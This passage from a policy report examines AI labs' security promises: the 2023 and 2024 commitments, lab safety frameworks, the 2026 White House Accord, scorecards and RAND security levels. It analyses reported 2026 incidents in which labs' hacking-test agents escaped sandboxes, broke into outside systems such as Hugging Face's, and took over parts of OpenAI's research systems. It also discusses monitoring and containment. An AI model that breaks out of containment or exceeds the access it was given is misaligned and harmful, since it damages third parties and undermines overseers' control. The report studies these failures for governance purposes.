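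None of this refutes EFF's case for acting now on demonstrated risks. Sandboxes can be worth requiring even if they will eventually be too weak. But the 2026 breaches don't show that the more serious warnings about AI are wrong. They happened when precautions were poor, so they provide little evidence about what more capable models would do under good precautions.

The advice to follow longstanding practice also has a practical problem, because the practice may be changing. Technology companies have isolated their sandboxes from the internet for a generation, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). After the breaches, specialists began to debate connecting them. Security firms argue that measuring what a model can do requires realistic conditions, and one proposal is to allow controlled internet access, according to The Next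 Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026).

If the industry adopts that proposal, a law that only required labs to follow best practice would allow more exposure than the old custom did. That might be justified for some tests, but the people whose systems are at risk have no say in what the industry counts as best practice. A law could instead require the lab to show either that the test cannot reach any outside systems or that the owners of those it can reach have given permission.

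EFF's insistence on documented harm has its own drawback. Before 2026, a break-in by a lab's own test agents was a speculative risk. Despite the UK government's warning in 2023, a lawmaker who applied EFF's test strictly would have waited until someone was harmed before acting. Waiting may be tolerable when the first case exposes a few hundred rows of data, but it is much less so if the first case shuts down a hospital.

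EFF has a partial answer, because a general duty not to take unreasonable risks would cover dangers that nobody had listed in advance. Labs had also recorded many runs in which models tried to leave their sandboxes but harmed nobody, and a lawmaker could reasonably treat those records as documentation of a risk. Whether a harm counts as documented or speculative then depends heavily on whether labs have to report their near misses. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* notes that US law often doesn't clearly require this, a gap that the kind of law EFF wants could close.

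### Can voluntary measures work?

Public Citizen's conclusion goes further than the evidence. The incidents show that several labs' voluntary precautions failed in 2026, but not that such measures can never work. California's law on frontier labs was in force during the incidents, but concluding from this that laws never work would be just as hasty.

In SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period*, Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, gives the reporting of software flaws as one example of a voluntary security measure that improved. Researchers and software makers began cooperating voluntarily, and the arrangement became more effective once organisations added clear ways to submit reports, deadlines for responding, legal protection for researchers and public accountability.

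Kelley's examples support Public Citizen's argument more than they first seem to. Kelley thinks voluntary programmes work only when they create real accountability. By this account, voluntary security standards gain force when customers, auditors, insurers and regulators start to expect them. A company that could lose its insurance isn't regulating itself in the sense that Public Citizen objects to. So the useful disagreement is over whether anyone outside a lab can penalise it for breaking a promise, and in most of the 2026 tests it wasn't clear that anyone could.

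The incidents provide better evidence against voluntary reporting than against voluntary precautions. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that the public knew about the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases only because the companies chose to reveal them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. The argument fits Anthropic much better than OpenAI. According to Porcaro, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

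Google's long silence about its break-ins points to another weakness of voluntary reporting. When a lab reported no incidents, the public couldn't tell whether it had had any.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

Some sceptics distrust the labs' warnings as much as their security, and one argument is that frightening people about AI helps to sell it. In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter calling for collective action on cyber defence. Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* compared the letter to a "fear-mongering commercial" for AI-powered protection against AI attacks, from companies that had helped to create the problem.

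The letter does serve commercial interests. It recommends giving more defenders AI with cyber capabilities, which the labs sell, and several of the other signatories sell security products. But Hugging Face, which had good reason to worry about AI attacks, signed it too, and Engadget conceded that many of the recommendations were sensible. Companies can profit from a true warning, so their commercial interest doesn't settle whether to believe this one.

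The marketing theory is a weak explanation of the breaches themselves. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and METR and Redwood Research read the agents' records of the attack. The House members cited that review as evidence when they asked for legislation. The breaches would also have been poor advertising, because they gave a competitor's customers, OpenAI's own customers and Congress a reason to doubt OpenAI's competence.

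The more serious suspicion is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, from the newsletter AI Central, describes a week in September when OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and dropped its opposition to four California bills, and Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. AI Central argues that the companies whose engineering caused the July breach largely wrote the response to it. Audits and legal duties require compliance staff, which the largest labs can afford more easily than developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

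AI Central also objects that the proposed remedies ignore what went wrong, because none of them addresses sandbox design or the rules for running dangerous tests. That objection is worth raising about any bill, but it doesn't fully apply to OpenAI's later, more detailed position. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments for binding security requirements and says that lessons from the incidents should strengthen monitoring, security and incident response.

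The same document also partly supports the sceptics. OpenAI wants requirements for frontier developers and also for the companies that host and run models, the organisations that offer them to the public, and users. Many hosting companies run open-weight models. Requiring everyone to secure the systems they control is reasonable in principle, but if a small host had to complete the same paperwork as OpenAI, the burden on the small host would be much heavier.

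Whether a rule protects the public or the largest labs depends mostly on whom it burdens and for what. California's revenue threshold spares most smaller rivals the heaviest duties. EFF's approach could also limit how much a rule favors the largest labs, because a duty that applies to dangerous tests barely burdens developers that don't run them, whatever their size, and most burdens labs that set hundreds of agents to hacking at once.

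Shutting out open-weight developers could make security worse. Rescorla argues that users need both hosted and open-weight models from developers they can trust, because a model from an untrusted source may behave maliciously even when it runs on the user's own computer. If compliance costs drove trustworthy open-weight developers out of the market, some of their users would probably turn to less trustworthy ones.

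## What have the labs promised about security?

The joint pledges that frontier AI labs signed before September 2026 dealt mainly with testing what models can do, protecting model weights from theft and deciding when a model is safe to release. They did not include a commitment to keep models from breaking into other people's computers. Some labs' own policies went further, but each lab decides for itself when the stricter parts apply.

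### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and a second group joined that September. Four of the commitments concern security.

The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, including cyber skills such as helping to find and exploit flaws in software. They also promised to treat unreleased model weights as core business secrets, which meant limiting access to people who need it for their work, watching for insiders who might steal the weights, and storing them securely. They said they would reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses in their AI systems. They also said they would "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

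These promises applied to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of mid-2023, so they covered the models in the 2026 incidents. They were supposed to last until laws on the same issues came into force. They included no penalty for breaking them, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

The clause on weights is fairly concrete, since an auditor could ask for the list of people with access and check whether each of them needs it. The clause on testing lists what a lab should look for but includes hardly anything about how to look for it safely. The clause on outside reports wouldn't have helped Hugging Face either, because it is meant to encourage people to report flaws in a lab's systems, and Hugging Face needed to know who was attacking its own systems.

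### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more had joined by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The signatories included companies outside the US, such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

The Seoul text repeats the White House promises on testing, weights and outside reports. It adds that each company will publish a framework defining when a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company will keep them below that point. Each company also promises not to develop or release a model if it can't keep the risks below that point.

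This was the first joint pledge to clearly cover development as well as release. Companies are to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before and during training "as appropriate". Each company has a lot of room to decide what is appropriate and chooses its own risk threshold, so one with a high tolerance for risk can keep the promise quite easily.

The companies are again mostly responsible for checking their own compliance. They promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. The text sets no penalty for breaking the commitments.

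### The labs' own frameworks

METR compared the frontier safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe protections for models in use, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine specify when the company would hold back a release, and eight specify when it would stop developing a model. The frameworks therefore do address internal work, but less consistently than theft and release.

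OpenAI's 2025 framework has two cyber thresholds. One of them, "High", applies to models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. For these models, OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release and suitable security controls during development.

OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards while such a model is being developed, even if the company never plans to release it. It is supposed to stop developing the model until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would look like.

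Other labs set different thresholds. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is reached when a model gives attackers enough extra help to cause severe harm. At that point, the company calls for protecting the model's weights at roughly RAND's SL2, one of the lower security levels. Meta's thresholds depend on what a model would uniquely enable, and the company has said it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and it can't reduce the risk. In the version of its policy that METR compared, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a risk to investigate but set no fixed threshold for them. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy.

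The companies mostly check themselves. All twelve frameworks include accountability provisions, but METR describes these as intentions to set up internal and external oversight. OpenAI bases its thresholds on accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, which an internal safety advisory group approves. All twelve frameworks also provide for updates, so a company can rewrite a clause it finds inconvenient. California law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the exact wording matters more than it did when the companies wrote it.

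### What the industry says it has achieved

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, described the industry's work to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) credited the Forum with an agreement to share information about frontier AI threats, which he called the first of its kind. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have signed the agreement, which covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Meserole also cited more than $10 million for security research and evaluations, and new practices and standards for managing risk.

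These activities are real, but nothing in the testimony connects them to a reduction in incidents. The sum is also small for six companies of this size over almost three years. It is a tenth of the value of the computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive later asked OpenAI alone to provide.

The labs' agreement to share warnings couldn't help with incidents that nobody had noticed. By the day of the hearing, models from Anthropic and Google had already broken into outside companies' systems, but the labs only began to learn of those cases in late July. OpenAI's staff, however, had noticed agents on the internet in late May. Anthropic began searching its old test runs two months later, after OpenAI's public announcement, so if OpenAI sent any private warning before then, it didn't prompt a search.

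The testimony is more convincing about good practice. Meserole told the subcommittee that securing frontier AI doesn't require starting from scratch, and recommended layered defences, access controls and continuous monitoring. He explained that a model's failures are hard to predict, but firm controls on the environment it runs in can contain the damage. Agents should also have only the powers they need for a task.

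Security researchers said much the same after the breaches. The Forum can fairly claim to have understood the problem in advance, but this makes the labs' conduct harder to excuse. Their own industry body was recommending layered defences and continuous monitoring while the labs ran their most dangerous tests without them.

### New pledges in 2026

President Trump's June order asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order says nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

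After the breaches, the industry also started joint efforts such as the Open Security AI Alliance. The pledge most relevant to internal testing came in September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that labs should slow the development of new models until safeguards catch up. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Amodei thought regulation would be the most effective way to do this. The regulation would require every US frontier lab to be transparent, undergo outside audits and have evaluators permanently inside the company. Altman agreed in a post on X and committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators.

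The labs' promise of outside access could let outsiders see the work in which the 2026 failures happened. But the labs negotiate the terms of that access, and a lab that narrows them faces no penalty beyond criticism.

Amodei had also asked for more than companies can promise on their own, since a lab can invite evaluators in but can't require its competitors to do the same.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

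On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a one-page accord at the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments.

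The Accord describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

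The first layer also contains the sentence most relevant to the breaches. Each company is to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The September text gave no dates, but administration officials and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House statement sets a weaker commitment for the boards. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January to review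 compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Stan also points out that the auditors, once hired, have no deadline for finishing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and write the minimum standards the auditor will use. Two companies could both report a successful audit even if one faced much easier checks than the other.

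Connor Martin used to help run the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The committee's agreements with companies must be effective, and officials must be able to verify, monitor and enforce them. Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the Accord does not meet these standards. The Accord's central sentence says what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do. The word "will" appears only where they agree to meet regularly about standards and best practices.

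That reading is a little harsh, because the closing passage, as quoted by the Western Journal, includes the words "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is a statement about the signatories' own conduct. The December dates also make parts of the Accord easier to verify, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But the more important promises remain vague. Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, noted that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or say how anyone would measure them, according to Nautilus.

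The Accord sets no penalty. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta, a former Google policy lead now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies think tank, suggested a possible way to enforce it. He said the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

FTC enforcement would work best for the clearest promises. The agency could show fairly easily that a company had failed to hire an auditor, but it would struggle to show that internal controls weren't "robust" when no text defines the word. It would also have to be willing to bring a case under a president who praised the Accord for its "self-policing".

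Mehta thinks companies have their own reason to comply, because people won't use AI they don't trust. Martin doubts that commercial incentives have changed. He thinks spending more on safety makes business sense only when the next dollar spent there earns as much as a dollar spent on improving models.

Both can be right, depending on what the public finds out. A company that might lose customers over a break-in has a reason to prevent one, but a weaker reason if it can keep the break-in quiet, as Google did for weeks. None of the Accord's four layers requires a company to tell victims or the public about an incident.

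Even some supporters regard the Accord as unfinished. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House, welcomed the independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders. That change would deal with the Accord's main weakness, which is that an auditor who reports only to the company can find a serious problem without anyone outside learning of it.

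### Which promises did the incidents break?

The table compares the promises with the Hugging Face breach and with Anthropic's four break-ins.

| Promise | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023: test models for cyber skills | Kept, and the test caused the breach | Kept, and tests caused the break-ins |
| White House, 2023: protect unreleased weights | No known theft of weights, though agents later took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | No known theft of weights |
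| Seoul, 2024: assess and manage severe risks during development as well as release | Arguably broken, since staff saw warnings and let the test continue | Arguably broken, since nobody checked the internet connection |
| Lab's own framework | Depends on the models' rating and on what counts as a security control | No clear breach, since the 2025 version set no fixed cyber threshold |
| Government testing before release, 2026 | Didn't apply to the research model | Didn't apply to internal tests |
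| Accord, 2026: models don't hack in unintended ways | Would have been broken, but OpenAI hadn't signed yet | Would have been broken, but Anthropic hadn't signed yet |

The Seoul commitments are the best basis for calling the incidents broken promises, because they cover development and ask companies to manage risks effectively. But they concern severe risks, and each company defines those for itself. A lab could reply that a few hundred rows of exposed data, or even control of some of Hugging Face's servers, fell well below the catastrophes its framework covers. That would be a correct reading of the commitments, and a good reason to change their wording.

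OpenAI's own framework comes closer to addressing the actual failure. If the models it was testing were at the High level, the company had promised suitable security controls during their development. However, METR's comparison describes security in these frameworks mainly as protection against weight theft. In July, OpenAI's agents got out, but nobody stole anything from the company. Controls can protect weights well while doing little to contain an agent, so a critic would have to argue that the promise covered both theft and escape.

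The agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July may have tested the company's promise to protect its model weights more than the breach itself did. No published account reports that weights left the company. But the 2023 commitment required OpenAI to store weights securely as well as prevent their theft, and controls that failed against a lab's own agents might also fail against an intruder.

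The older promises addressed internal work. The White House text covers unreleased weights, which are internal by definition, and eight of the twelve frameworks specify when a company would stop development. But the promises lacked a simple rule for tests, such as proving that a sandbox is closed before putting a hacking model in it. Anthropic added that rule for its outside testers only after the break-ins.

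The Accord does address this kind of incident, but its scope is unclear. Its monitoring clause mentions training and deployment but not testing. The hacking clause isn't clearly limited to those stages, and it refers to a company's models, so it should also apply when a contractor such as Irregular runs them. The word "unintended" fits these cases because the testers wanted the models to attack a particular target and the models attacked the wrong one.

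Taken literally, "ensure" means that a single break-in by one agent breaks the promise, and a lab running hundreds of thousands of tests will probably break it eventually. Companies will presumably say that they promised reasonable efforts. The minimum standards due in January could settle what the promise requires by specifying, for example, how quickly staff must notice a violation or who can stop a run. If the standards leave out such details, outsiders will have the same argument about the next incident.

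### Had OpenAI's models reached "Critical"?

If either model in the Hugging Face breach had reached OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, the company should have had safeguards in place during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. The breach would then look much more like a broken promise.

There is a reasonable case that one of OpenAI's models reached the company's Critical threshold. OpenAI's general definition of Critical is a risk of severe harm through a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Without human help, the agents found and used a previously unknown flaw and took over production machines at a real company while pursuing a test score. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI itself called the incident "unprecedented".

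The details of the incident fit the Critical threshold less well. The first route to Critical requires finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, but the unknown flaws the agents are known to have found were mostly in one package server. The second requires new strategies against well-defended targets, but researchers who studied the attack found that its techniques were old. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* that the agents also relied on Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left publicly exposed.

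The threshold is also written for a single model, but about 700 agents took part in the attack and shared what they learned. Avcioglu reports that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so size doesn't explain its success. A model that falls short of Critical on its own might reach it when many agents work together, and an evaluation that runs one agent at a time could miss this.

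The breach therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI had crossed its own Critical threshold, though it gave the company a strong reason to check. In August, OpenAI said that internal evaluations suggested a different model, the then-upcoming Astra, might meet that threshold (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). The company had paused internal work on Astra on 7 August until it could meet stricter security requirements, and the pause was still in force on 18 August. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

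The pause shows that a lab can act before release when a model may have reached a threshold, but it came after the breach. Basing containment on a model's rating is also a basic problem for cyber tests, because the lab has to run the model in a hacking test to find out the rating. If it uses the weaker containment until the results come in, it runs the most dangerous test with too little protection. The safer approach is to treat a new model as Critical until tests show that it isn't, which is roughly what OpenAI did with Astra once it thought the model might qualify.

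## Do the labs do what they promised?

Most of the evidence on whether labs keep their security promises comes from researchers who score what the labs publish. In December 2026, press reports added a rating of how well OpenAI and Anthropic actually protect their model weights. Both labs have some of the highest scores for what they publish, but a capable foreign state could probably still steal their weights.

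### Marks for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments on 30 indicators. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent (25 points out of 30), and Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent. The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, when Apple had been a signatory for only five months and the others for more than 15.

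Protecting model weights was the weakest area. The 16 companies earned eight of a possible 48 points on its three indicators, an average of 17 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points each, and Amazon and Google got one each. The 17 percent figure also appears in the abstract of the shortened version prepared for the 2025 AIES conference.

The results section of the same version gives an average of 22.9 percent. The difference comes from how the data company Palantir was scored. The paper's introduction lists it among the eleven companies that scored zero, while the detailed score sheet gives it full marks by default because it doesn't develop frontier models. Leaving Palantir out gives 18 percent, so the lower figure is the better one to use.

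The companies had promised, for example, a "robust insider threat detection program" to protect unreleased weights. Wang and colleagues turned this into a yes-or-no indicator of whether a company had documented such a programme for its models or AI services. They gathered policies, technical reports and blog posts by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks and news reports so that each company's score depended on its own disclosures. Two of them scored every company independently, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

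Anthropic got the point because its safety policy mentioned an insider risk programme. OpenAI got a zero, with the note "No evidence found". The reference beside that note is a 2024 article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", so OpenAI was apparently working on something similar. Nvidia and Salesforce both sell insider-threat detection, but they also got zeros because neither had clearly stated that it used such tools to protect its own AI.

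On the next indicator, Anthropic lost out because its policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically mention access to weights. A company could therefore gain or lose a third of its marks for weight security through the wording of one paragraph.

These zeros could easily reflect secrecy rather than inaction, but secrecy is a better reason for withholding details than for publishing nothing. Wang and colleagues note that at least one company satisfied each of the weight-security indicators, so some disclosure is clearly possible. For example, a thief would learn very little from a statement that only staff who need the weights can access them.

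The choice of model explains some of the zeros. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, and Meta's was Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. Meta's promise still covered its unreleased models, but it had less to report than a company that keeps its flagship's weights private.

The scores also involve a lot of judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 76 percent of the 480 decisions. Roughly half of all decisions were a yes, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

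The overall average of 53 percent is also a poor guide to security. Half of the companies make no audio or image models and so by default received all four points for watermarking, as many as Apple earned in total. The averages for the commitments on security and testing are lower, at 35 percent for testing models and 34 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic got full marks on both.

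Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74 percent on average, and the other companies scored 41 percent. Some of the members' points came from membership, because the researchers counted the Forum as a channel for sharing information about risks. The first companies to sign also scored higher than later ones, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments were closer to what the early signatories already did. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the commitments changed a company's behavior.

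These findings describe 2024. The study's flagship models include OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which was involved in the break-ins of 2026. Most of the leading labs have rewritten their safety frameworks since then. A company's score may now understate how much it publishes about its security, or reflect practices it has since stopped.

### The AI Safety Index

A more recent scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. It rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The ratings reflect how good a company's practices are, whether or not the company promised them, so they only partly measure compliance.

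The Institute's staff collected public documents and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards in the domains they knew about, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The experts included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. The Institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

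| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
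| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

OpenAI's grade is a C in the scorecard but a C+ in one passage of the text. The discrepancy is minor, since OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

OpenAI's 83 percent from Wang and colleagues is compatible with its C here, because a company can document most of what it promised and still fall well short of what experts consider adequate. Both studies rely heavily on the same companies' documents, so their similar ranking of the leading labs is weaker confirmation than it would be if their sources were independent.

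Some of the index's indicators have little to do with keeping promises or with safety practice. One records whether a company answered the Institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely, a statement that a lab with excellent security could disagree with.

The Future of Life Institute's index of AI safety has almost no information on the security of model weights. The institute says it couldn't assess what companies invest in protecting weights because they rarely disclose it, so it looked at how they assess the cyber risks of their models instead. Readers therefore can't use the best-known scorecard of AI safety to check whether the labs kept the most concrete security promise they made in 2023.

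### Did the grades give any warning?

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June 2026, and it says on the index's web page that the index doesn't cover later events. Several of the year's break-ins had already happened by then, but none was public, so the graders couldn't have known about them.

The four companies whose models are known to have broken into outside systems during tests have the four highest grades in the index, so anyone who used the grades to predict whose models would do this would have been wrong. This doesn't mean that higher grades indicate more dangerous models. These four labs run a lot of hacking tests, all used the contractor Irregular, and have disclosed more than their competitors. A company with an F may have had similar incidents without noticing or reporting them.

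The risk assessment domain shows why. OpenAI ranked first, and the Institute credited the leading labs with careful testing, including tests on versions of their models trained not to refuse requests. Such tests are good practice for measuring what a model can do, but they are also the kind that went wrong in July. None of the domain's six indicators measures whether a lab can contain the model during a test, so a lab could raise its grade by running more dangerous tests in the same insecure sandbox.

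Other parts of the index deal more directly with the risks of labs using models internally, which the Institute called "under-examined". OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing of a model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the Institute recommended evaluating the risks before such use. The index also includes an indicator on whether labs have technical controls to detect and prevent misbehaviour by models used internally. This indicator is part of the existential safety domain, in which no lab scored above a D+.

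These were reasonable warnings about a neglected area, but they were too general to act on. The same domain also covers research output and long-term plans, so a poor grade could mean several things. Nobody could have learned from a D+ that OpenAI had live monitors on most of its internal coding agents but none on its hacking tests.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The 2024 Seoul commitments include a promise to publish a safety framework, which outsiders can easily check. Seven of the nine companies in the index signed the commitments. Wang and colleagues list Mistral and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) among the original signatories, but according to the Future of Life Institute, neither had published a framework by June 2026. The other five signatories in the index had.

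METR's December 2025 comparison covered only twelve frameworks, though there were twenty signatories, so at least eight had apparently not published one. These are the clearest broken promises in the record, and the easiest to establish, because the signatories failed to produce a document they had promised.

It is much harder to find out whether the other companies follow their frameworks. The Institute found no internal or external audit in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and it couldn't establish who decides whether xAI releases a model. Anthropic promises a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. OpenAI's framework requires independent security audits for models that reach its High threshold. If the companies published the results, these reviews would be better evidence of compliance than either scorecard.

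The graders also found that four leading labs had weakened their pledges to pause development. This makes compliance harder to measure, because a company that weakens a promise before breaking its original terms will still appear to have kept it.

Other projects examine some of the same questions. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates the quality of labs' frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. AI Lab Watch, which tracks labs' efforts to prevent catastrophic risks, was last updated in September 2025. That same month, the OECD analysed companies' answers to a G7 questionnaire. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven White House signatories about their progress, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information or rewarding outside reports. These projects are useful, but they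 too depend mostly on what companies choose to write down.

### How the RAND levels work

None of these studies measured how hard it would be to steal a model, which is what the RAND security levels are meant to describe. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced the levels in a 2024 report to give developers and policymakers a shared vocabulary, because people who agreed that model weights should be "secure" could have very different attackers in mind.

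Each level therefore answers the question of whom the protections would probably stop.

| Level | The most capable attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies on a routine operation |
| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies when the theft is a top priority |

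A lab that meets one security level should also withstand the attackers described at lower levels. SL4 and SL5 differ largely in how badly a state wants the weights. Some states could put years of work and their best people into a single target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

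RAND also suggested protections for each level, but called them preliminary. A rating is therefore partly a judgement about whether a set of defences would hold, and two competent assessors could disagree. It also doesn't measure whether a lab's own models can get out. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, runs Irregular, the contractor whose test environments were connected to the internet by mistake despite his expertise in protecting weights from theft.

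### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. It attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the newspaper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what it would take to stop a highly capable state such as China. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, who said the labs could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

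Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, Free Press Journal reported. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The admission about insiders fits a rating just below level 3, because level 3 requires stopping insiders.

An older estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who works on security for AI data centres. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving solidly into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of level 4, but stressed that no lab states its level publicly.

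Together, these make the rating credible despite the unnamed sources. But nobody has published the assessments, so outsiders don't know who carried them out, when, or which protections were missing. "At or just below" is also imprecise, because a lab fully at level 3 should be able to stop a dishonest employee, while a lab below it might not be able to.

Anthropic responded that defending against advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a national security matter that requires cooperation with government. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

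An Anthropic spokesperson also said the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and put strict limits on the computers used for development, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. Those steps require a company to give something up, so they are better evidence of effort than a statement about priorities. In its reply, as reported, OpenAI didn't dispute the rating or describe any new measures.

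The measures Rosen lists as missing would all make research slower, which may be why progress on them is slow. The labs would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over their suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Isolating the systems would also have helped with the escaped agents, so it is one of the few measures that address both problems.

ynet noted that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. This is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled spy would try to copy the weights undetected.

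### The rating and the labs' own frameworks

No lab's level can be compared with the one its own framework calls for, because the necessary information doesn't exist.

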